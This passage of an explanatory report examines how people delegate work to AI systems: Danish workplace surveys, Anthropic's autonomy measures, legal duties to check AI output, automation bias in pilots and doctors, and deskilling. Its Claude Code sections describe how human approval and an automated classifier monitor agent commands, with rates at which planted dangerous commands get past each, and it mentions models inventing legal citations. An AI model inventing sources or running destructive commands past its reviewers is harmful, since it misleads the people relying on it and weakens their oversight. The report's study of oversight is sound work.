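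Some workers were already doing the reorganising that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8% of users whose employers took no measures and roughly 17% of those whose employers were active. About 35% of the new tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing usage policies. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% also reported extra work, largely from monitoring their students' AI use.

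None of this had changed pay or recorded hours. The 2026 analysis rules out average effects above 2% up to December 2024, and finds none even where employers combined all three measures. It adds six months of payroll records to the 2025 version but uses the same late-2024 survey, which took place before Claude Code or the Codex agent went on sale. The Danish results are therefore good evidence on how employers affect chatbot use, but they provide little evidence about handing whole jobs to agents.

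### The same model in different products

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index compares how much people leave to Claude in different products. A classifier rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1, where it decides nothing for itself, to 5, where its autonomy is extreme. Translating a document scores low because the text largely determines the answer, while building a website involves many choices. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chatbot and in Cowork, its agent for office work.

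About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of work in Claude Code. The median blog post, for example, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The rest of the difference came from a different mix of work.

Claude Code users also used more capable models. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, handled 54% of their sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, the gap narrowed from 0.37 to 0.26 points. About 70% of the gap therefore remains within one family of models, which suggests that capability alone doesn't determine how much people delegate.

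The product may not explain all of the remaining gap. People who choose a coding agent are more technical, and they may open it when they want to hand over a whole job. The Sonnet comparison also doesn't control for the mix of work. If that mix again accounts for a third of the gap, only about 0.17 points would reflect more delegation of similar work. Cowork is also an agent, so grouping it with the chatbot may hide some of the effect of design.

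Design can still plausibly affect how people delegate. A chat window returns a draft and waits for the user to request the next step, while a coding agent can open the files, make a change, run the tests and try again before it reports back. Default permissions also matter, because each approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop and check the work.

Model capability still matters, because a product that runs unattended for an hour is useless if its model goes wrong after five minutes. Anthropic sells both products and used its own model to rate autonomy, but it has little to gain from finding that its best models matter less than the software around them.

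### Legal duties to check

Most professional rules let people delegate drafting but keep them responsible for checking the result. In 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in Formal Opinion 512 that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers can therefore check less as a tool proves reliable, but they remain responsible for justifying the lighter check.

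Courts have punished lawyers who filed AI-generated citations without checking them. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk contempt proceedings and referral to their regulator. Invented citations kept appearing, and by the end of 2025 researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed hundreds of court decisions about them.

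A small fine may not be enough to make lawyers check citations. Suppose checking a brief takes a lawyer two hours, worth $600, and an unchecked brief has a 2% chance of containing an invented case that someone notices. With a $5,000 fine, the expected cost of not checking is $100, so she saves money by skipping the check. If she would also lose a client worth $50,000, the expected cost rises to $1,100, and checking is cheaper. Publicity and professional discipline may therefore deter lawyers more than the fine does.

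Legal risk can also stop delegation before it begins. Many Danish employers restricted ChatGPT early on because they worried about confidential data and accuracy. By late 2024 only about 6% of workers had employers that prohibited chatbots, so most of the early restrictions lasted no more than two years. Humlum and Vestergaard found that bans persisted in some occupations, such as financial advice and law. A ban on drafting with a chatbot is easier to relax than a duty to read what it drafts, so adoption may recover quickly while unchecked work remains rare.

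The EU's AI Act regulates both the design of high-risk AI systems and their use. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

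These rules don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Most everyday office delegation, such as having a model draft a sales report, falls outside the high-risk category.

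Article 14 could speed or slow delegation, and nobody can measure its effect before it applies. A bank that has to employ trained reviewers may decide that automated credit assessment isn't worth the cost. Another bank may have held back because it didn't know how much oversight a court would consider adequate, and a published standard could persuade it to go ahead. Some of that uncertainty will remain, because Article 14 doesn't say what share of decisions a person has to examine.

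### What workers want to keep

Workers may also resist handing over tasks, or press for it. Shao and colleagues, for their WORKBank database, asked workers how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Before answering, participants considered job security and whether they enjoyed the task. The average answer was above the middle of a five-point scale for 46.1% of 844 tasks. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or above, and 6.2% averaged 2 or below. An average near the middle can hide disagreement, since a task that half of workers want to keep and half want to hand over could average 3.

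The most common reason for wanting automation, cited in 69% of favourable responses, was to free time for more valuable work. When Shao and colleagues asked people about using AI in their daily work, 28% voiced worries or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% doubted the systems' accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs and 16% said AI lacked human qualities. Better systems could win over many of the doubters, but they might well increase the fear of job loss. The answers date from early 2025, when systems were much weaker.

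*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults with experience of AI. Each participant considered nine scenarios, each from a different area of life, and rated how much of the task an AI system should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Ratings averaged 1.96 for work, below travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) but above mental health (1.51). Only 11% of answers about work favoured handing over the entire task. Participants would still pay more for AI help at work than in any other area, a median of about $9 a month.

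In a study by Wheeler and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. After the researchers accounted for other factors, each extra point of trust was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling was associated with wanting slightly less (0.08 points), and privacy concerns made no detectable difference. Participants answered every question about the same imagined scenario, which may inflate the link with trust. They were also unusually favourable to AI, and 62% reported a positive attitude.

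Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Their coded answers support this only weakly. Participants who wanted some automation described how the AI should work. In 48% of the usable answers, they asked it to carry out the task or produce the result, and in 66% they asked for help or collaboration, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. The question was open-ended, so many people may have taken that right for granted. If so, a product without it would give them less control than they expected.

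Workers' preferences affect the pace only where workers can choose whether to use AI. A freelance translator can refuse to use it and accept the lost income. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Shopify as a company that treats AI use as a baseline expectation, so its employees have less choice. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations most eager for automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude chatbot use around the end of 2024. Some of those occupations may be small, but the figure suggests that workers' desire to hand over tasks had little to do with whether they used the chatbot.

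The person who decides to delegate may not be the one whose job is at risk. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for the June index, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. More than a third gave a junior colleague at least a 60% chance of losing theirs. The sample overrepresents programmers and managers. Still, if managers make most decisions about agents, junior staff's worries may do little to slow the handover.

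### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate stages. Rapid progress in methods doesn't speed up the later stages by the same amount, because firms have to learn what a system is good for and change how they work.

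They expect safety to slow the handover most. Where mistakes can kill people or deprive them of their liberty, organisations need evidence that a system works in their own setting, and they can gather it only as fast as cases arise. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good accuracy, but the tool missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it at a hospital. After such failures, buyers and regulators reasonably ask for trials, which take time however good the next model is.

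Outside these areas, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the history of electrification and from the difference between trying a tool and depending on it. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. The Danish workers whose new tasks involve reviewing AI output fit that expectation, and so do the pay records, which were unchanged at least up to 2024.

Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two very different forecasts of AI's economic effects. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

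### The case for a faster handover

The opposing case begins with the claim that reorganising could become cheaper. In the factory example, the old plant survives because a new one costs $25 a unit to build. If that cost fell to $10, the new plant could sell at $75 and undercut the old plant's $80, so the old plant's owner would have to rebuild or close. Agents may lower the cost of reorganising because they can do part of the work, such as connecting old software, cleaning up records and writing down procedures, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on this point, though agents cannot settle who has authority over a decision or persuade a regulator to accept less evidence.

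Competition could then spread the change. A new firm has no old routines to change, so it can organise its work around AI from the start, just as a new manufacturer could design its factory around electric power. Established firms can adapt slowly only while their customers stay with them. Licences, long contracts and trust will protect a hospital from competition for longer than they protect an advertising agency.

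Falling AI prices also speed up delegation, but much more where cheaper computing replaces human review, for example by running thousands of software tests. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. But if a job costs $2 in computing and $40 in human review, a 90% fall in the price of computing only reduces the total from $42 to $40.20.

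Recent adoption of agents is the most direct evidence for a fast handover. OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments switched to Codex within months. But OpenAI had removed most of the usual obstacles for its staff, so the case also supports the view that organisations set the pace.

### Observations that would separate the two views

| What to observe | If institutions set the pace | If capability and competition set it |
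|---|---|---|
| Firms that get a much better model but change nothing else | Delegation barely rises | Delegation rises within months |
| The gap between employers that promote AI and those that don't | It lasts for years | Slow firms catch up or lose customers |
| Review of routine medical and legal work | It continues even when errors are rare | Regulators and insurers soon accept spot checks |
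| Firms built around AI | They stay small in regulated fields | They take business from established firms |

The timing of changes inside firms would be especially useful for telling whether delegation grows because models improve or because organisations change. A new model usually reaches all of a supplier's customers at about the same time, but each firm chooses when to train its staff or give agents access to its systems. Capability is the more likely cause if delegation jumps at every firm when the model arrives, whereas jumps at different times, soon after each firm's own changes, would make the organisation the more likely cause. Another round of the Danish survey could test this if it included questions on when employers made their changes, how much of each task AI now does and how much of the result anyone checks.

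A fall in checking would be harder to interpret. Firms may review less because they have good evidence that errors are rare, which would support the fast view, or because reviewers are busy and the last hundred results looked fine.

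## Over-reliance: when people stop checking

After an automated system has worked well for a while, people watch it less closely and miss many of its remaining errors. Psychologists showed this in flight simulators in the 1990s, and later studies found similar lapses among radiologists, other doctors and people using coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 86% of paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command when it appeared among routine ones. It is harder to show that people are making a mistake when they stop checking, because checks take time and most find nothing wrong.

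### Appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate when people use a system only where it does better than the alternative, taking into account the effort of checking its output. Over-reliance means accepting output or skipping checks when the expected harm from errors outweighs the effort saved. Under-reliance means doing a task oneself, or checking the output at length, when relying on the system would have worked better.

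The same person can both over-rely and under-rely on a system. Suppose a bookkeeper's software misclassifies 1% of receipts, and checking one takes her 30 seconds, worth $0.25. A mistake on a stationery receipt costs $2 to fix later, so the expected loss from not checking is $0.02, and she should skip the check. A mistake on a tax document brings a $500 penalty, which makes the expected loss $5, so she should check it. She under-relies on the software for stationery if she checks everything and over-relies on it for tax documents if she checks nothing.

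Researchers rarely know how much harm errors cause, so they usually count right and wrong answers instead. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports two such measures for 46 physicians working in dermatology, both of which would be 100% under ideal reliance. Each physician answered 16 examination-style questions alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an AI assistant that searches medical texts, and could change their answer. When physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their original answer in 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%).

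Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. They rejected 61 correct answers from CORA. They also changed 23 of their own correct answers to wrong ones, 17 of them in cases where CORA was wrong. Under-reliance lowered their score more than over-reliance did, though in a clinic one harmful treatment could outweigh several missed improvements.

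### Complacency and automation bias

People show automation complacency when they pay less attention to monitoring a system that usually works, and automation bias when they use a system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves.

For example, a pharmacist might use software to screen prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. After a year without trouble, she stops reading the prescriptions that the software passes, which is complacency. If it then passes a dangerous combination and she dispenses it, she makes an error of omission, failing to act because the system raised no alarm. If the software instead flags a safe combination and she refuses the prescription, she makes an error of commission, acting on a wrong instruction. In this case she is paying attention to the software, but she relies on its warning instead of doing her own research.

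Automation bias can also cause omissions, when someone treats the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

The word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every reason people miss things. If marks on a scan draw a radiologist's eyes away from an unmarked tumour, she may miss it even though she doesn't particularly trust the software, and telling her to trust it less would not change where she looks.

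### Two flight-simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

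After about 20 minutes, people using the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using the changeable one. Some people in the constant group had a routine that always performed poorly, so predictability seems to have mattered as well as quality. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do, which people who delegate usually have.

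Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on identical events, a design that Skitka's final report to NASA describes in detail. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

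The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

| Type of event | Number | Average correct with aid | Average correct without aid |
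|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Subtracting from the group's total gives the "about 6". When the aid gave no alert for an event, the researchers counted any button press as noticing it, so the scoring for those events was somewhat lenient for both groups.

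The aid helped overall, but a student who always obeyed it and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The gauges therefore added almost nothing to what the aid provided. If the aided students had done as well as the others on the 12 events where the aid failed, they would have scored about 95.

They also relied heavily on the aid without fully trusting it. On average, they thought 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. The more they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments, the more errors they made.

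### Whether experience protects people

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

Professional pilots made the same kind of error as Skitka's students. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots had been told that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

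Experience does reduce the problem in medical imaging. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

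| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested real software that detects aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels. Nine radiologists each read the same 20 brain scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The software had wrongly marked at least one spot on half the scans. Without the software, the three inexperienced readers were certain that such a spot was harmless in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of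 30 readings both with and without the software.

Yet the inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with its help, and they read faster when using it. A hospital that discouraged these readers from following the marks might avoid some needless scans but miss some aneurysms. Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the marks before the original images, which probably strengthened the software's influence.

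Omissions are common in imaging too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which readers' median detection rate for cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those cases less often and more briefly, which is consistent with the missing alert having lowered their vigilance.

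Drops this large may be unusual in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists. In 12 of those, a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the wrong prediction. The kind of error also affects how often people correct it. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologist to read a mammogram corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

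### Doctors with a language model

A language model's advice comes as fluent prose, so its errors may be harder to recognise than a stray mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

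Physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice could have been near 40 points.

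The trial shows that bad advice harms even trained doctors who are free to ignore it. But it had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The advice also contained an error in every second case, far more than most doctors would tolerate from a tool. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

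### A dangerous command in Claude Code

Coding agents turn review into a long series of small decisions. People who review each of Claude Code's actions by hand can face hundreds of approval requests a day, and users approve 97% of them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every command and rejects only the dangerous ones still approves 99.9%. To find out what people notice, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it had no effect.

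The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They caught it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests.

Several features of the experiment make these rates hard to apply to ordinary users. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, which probably made them careless. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say in its summary whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it wasn't, the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing human approval with an automated system, so it had an interest in the outcome.

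Many real users seem to find approval requests not worth reading, judging by their settings. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

### When skipping checks is rational

If errors are rare, people may be right not to look for them. Suppose one command in 1,000 is bad, each check takes ten seconds, and a programmer's time is worth $72 an hour, or two cents a second. Checking 1,000 commands takes nearly three hours and costs $200. Even if she catches every bad command, checking pays only when a bad one would do more than $200 of damage. If the worst outcome is ten minutes spent restoring a file, she should approve every command without checking.

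Now suppose she glances at each request for one second, which costs $20 per 1,000 requests and catches 13.6% of bad commands. The glance pays for itself once the damage from a bad command exceeds about $147 (20/0.136), so it can be a better bargain than a careful check when the stakes are low. But if a bad command would destroy $10,000 of work, careful checking saves a net $9,800 per 1,000 commands, while glancing saves a net $1,340.

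She could do better than either by choosing which commands to read. If 950 of them only display files and the bad one is always among the 50 that can delete or send something, checking those 50 carefully costs $10. If thrift explains how people check, they should therefore give more attention to commands that could do damage. The testers mostly approved an obviously dangerous command, which is evidence against such selective checking. But they lost nothing by approving it, so their inattention may have been thrifty.

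The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session, and this decline also has two possible explanations. The testers may have tired, or they may have learned from the safe commands to expect fewer bad ones. Someone who starts out expecting one bad command in 100, as firmly as if she had already seen 100 commands, should expect one in 150 after 50 safe ones. That is a fall of a third, much smaller than the fall in the catch rate. But someone who starts out expecting one in ten, only as firmly as if she had seen ten commands, should expect one in 60 after the same 50, a fall of five sixths, which is larger than the fall in the catch rate. Without knowing what the testers expected at the start, one can't tell learning from fatigue.

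It would be easier to show that people over-rely on AI if they checked its work no more carefully when more was at stake. Anthropic or another supplier could test this with consenting users working on their own projects, by adding fake warnings of varying severity to the requests they review and making sure that approving them does no harm. If users caught a warning that months of work would be deleted no more often than one about a temporary file, it would be hard to call their inattention a sensible way to save time. A firm could also compare the losses from errors that reviewers missed with the value of the time they saved.

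Some older experiments point to over-reliance. The pilots who shut down an engine did not meet the standard they endorsed. Skitka's students could have checked the aid by glancing elsewhere on the same screen. Not checking saved them attention but brought no measurable benefit, since they steered no more accurately than students without the aid and found the work just as difficult.

Calling people *complacent* also implies that they monitor less than they should, which requires a standard of good monitoring. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates one by assigning penalties to the ways people can divide their attention between tasks. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, and people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a way that incurred higher penalties.

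### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for example by recording their own answer first. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, this can reduce over-reliance but makes a tool less convenient or less satisfying to use. A manager who needs 20 minutes to assess a loan application and 5 to read the AI's assessment saves no time if she has to form her own view first.

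Recording an answer first also protects only partly. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did so before seeing CORA's answer, but they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

Training has a modest effect on over-reliance. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, all with the imperfect aid. Those given ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Those who had also learned about errors of omission and commission followed 2.59, about a third fewer, but missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no statistically reliable difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one or adding a second crew member. These results are compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent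 automation bias, since even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

### Explanations and citations

Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive, even though they ought to help people spot it. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased reliance without improving the combined accuracy of person and AI. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

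Citations had both effects in Chanda and colleagues' study. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and their behaviour differed sharply with that judgement:

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

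Following the citations was sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. It becomes a problem in the minority of cases where a source appears to support a wrong answer. The physician had started with the right answer in only 23 of these cases, so the 34.8% is a rough figure. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician already inclined to agree with CORA may have judged its sources more favorably. Reading sources also takes time, which reduces the time the tool saves.

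### Fewer and larger approvals

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. They evidently engage more with plans, which are rarer and describe the work in terms of what the user wants.

The comparison doesn't show that people catch more dangerous actions by reviewing plans. A user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or takes too long, and nobody has published a test with dangerous steps planted in plans. A plan can also leave out the step that matters. "Clean up old test data" sounds reasonable, but the risk depends on which folder the agent deletes. The time saved is clearer, since reading one plan for five minutes takes less than a third as long as checking 100 commands for ten seconds each.

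A firm could have reviewers approve the AI system's plan and separately confirm the few actions that nobody can undo. It would have to keep those confirmations rare, since a reviewer who sees 50 a day may treat them as routine.

The firm could also plant known errors among the items that people review. The 1993 experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, because people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied. Planting ten errors in every 1,000 items would raise the number of errors to find from 1 to 11 and show the firm how many its reviewers miss. But the reviewers would spend time on fake problems and might resent the exercise as a trap.

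### Delegating the checking too

Anthropic chose automated review, and on 14 August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Large organisations still had to opt in. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) checks each command in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

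In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and these rates hold, a dangerous command gets through about once in every 1,160 commands with human approval and once in every 9,100 with the classifier. If users respond by having agents run eight times as many commands, about as many dangerous ones will get through as before. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier may do worse on subtle mistakes that depend on what the user meant.

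Automated review uses some computing power and sometimes interrupts the agent. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions have included a block. With automated review, the user also delegates the checking as well as the work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the rest, a firm can have someone slowly read a sample of the commands that the classifier allowed. At ten seconds each, reading 200 of a week's 20,000 commands takes about 33 minutes. But if one command in 9,100 is a bad one that got through, a weekly sample of that size would include one only about once in 45 weeks, so the firm would also need to plant bad commands to test whether the classifier still works.

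## Loss of skill among experienced workers

People who check an AI system's work need to recognise a bad result, and most learned to do that by doing the work themselves. That ability may fade if a tool takes over the work. The evidence that this happens to experienced workers is suggestive but limited. Doctors in Poland found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics introduced it, while doctors in a Norwegian trial showed no clear loss of skill after they stopped using AI. Airline pilots keep most of their ability to handle the controls but have more trouble with the thinking that flying requires.

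### Two meanings of deskilling

In this report, deskilling means that a person loses a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable on its own, even though together they erode the skill.

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) made a different kind of deskilling famous. It argued that managers redesign jobs to need less skill by separating the planning of work from its execution, which makes workers cheaper and easier to replace. An insurer does this if it moves the valuation of storm damage into software and hires lower-paid clerks to type in the details. The job now needs less skill, even if every former assessor could still value a damaged roof. An assessor at another insurer might lose her skill even though nobody has redesigned her job. She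 might keep her title, pay and discretion but find after five years that she can't value a roof without the software.

Researchers sometimes conflate workers losing an ability with employers simplifying jobs. Hümmer and colleagues, in their German university survey, cite Braverman in support of what they call skill erosion. Their evidence is that participants felt less confident and that the share using AI for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. Neither finding shows that anyone lost an ability or that an employer simplified a job.

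### Lost ability and lost attention

A person may do worse without a tool because they have lost the skill, or because they no longer try or look as hard. A doctor used to seeing a box around every suspicious spot may search less carefully when the boxes are off, even though she could still find the spots if she searched as she once did.

Performance can drop too quickly for forgetting to explain it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave US adults a series of fraction problems. Some could use a chatbot that already had each answer. After 11 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three, the people who had used AI solved 71% on average, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

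Part of the gap probably comes from practice, since the people without AI had just worked through 11 problems themselves. Motivation may also have mattered. In an earlier version of the experiment, people who had lost the chatbot skipped 20% of the final problems, while the others skipped 11%. But that version may have kept more weak participants in the AI group. In the second version, the difference in skipping (10% versus 7%) could be due to chance. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to persist.

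To tell the two kinds of loss apart, researchers would have to take the tool away for several weeks, give people a good reason to try, and record their performance from the first case. People who have lost the skill will stay below their old level and recover only with practice, while those who still have it will return to that level as soon as they pay attention. The test also needs a score from before the tool arrived and a comparison group that never had it, because people's skills and the difficulty of their cases change even without the tool.

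### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

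In late 2021, four Polish centres taking part in a trial introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. For the trial, the equipment automatically turned the software on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on days when it was off in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

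Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

### Objections and replies

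The study's main weakness is that more than the software changed between the two periods it compares. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors with a heavier workload may have been tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether the doctors hurried.

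The patients in the second period were also slightly younger (a median age of 59 instead of 62), which should lower detection, and more of them were men (45.4% instead of 38.0%), which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues stress the second difference. They adjusted for both, but for age only by dividing patients at 60, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the records don't show.

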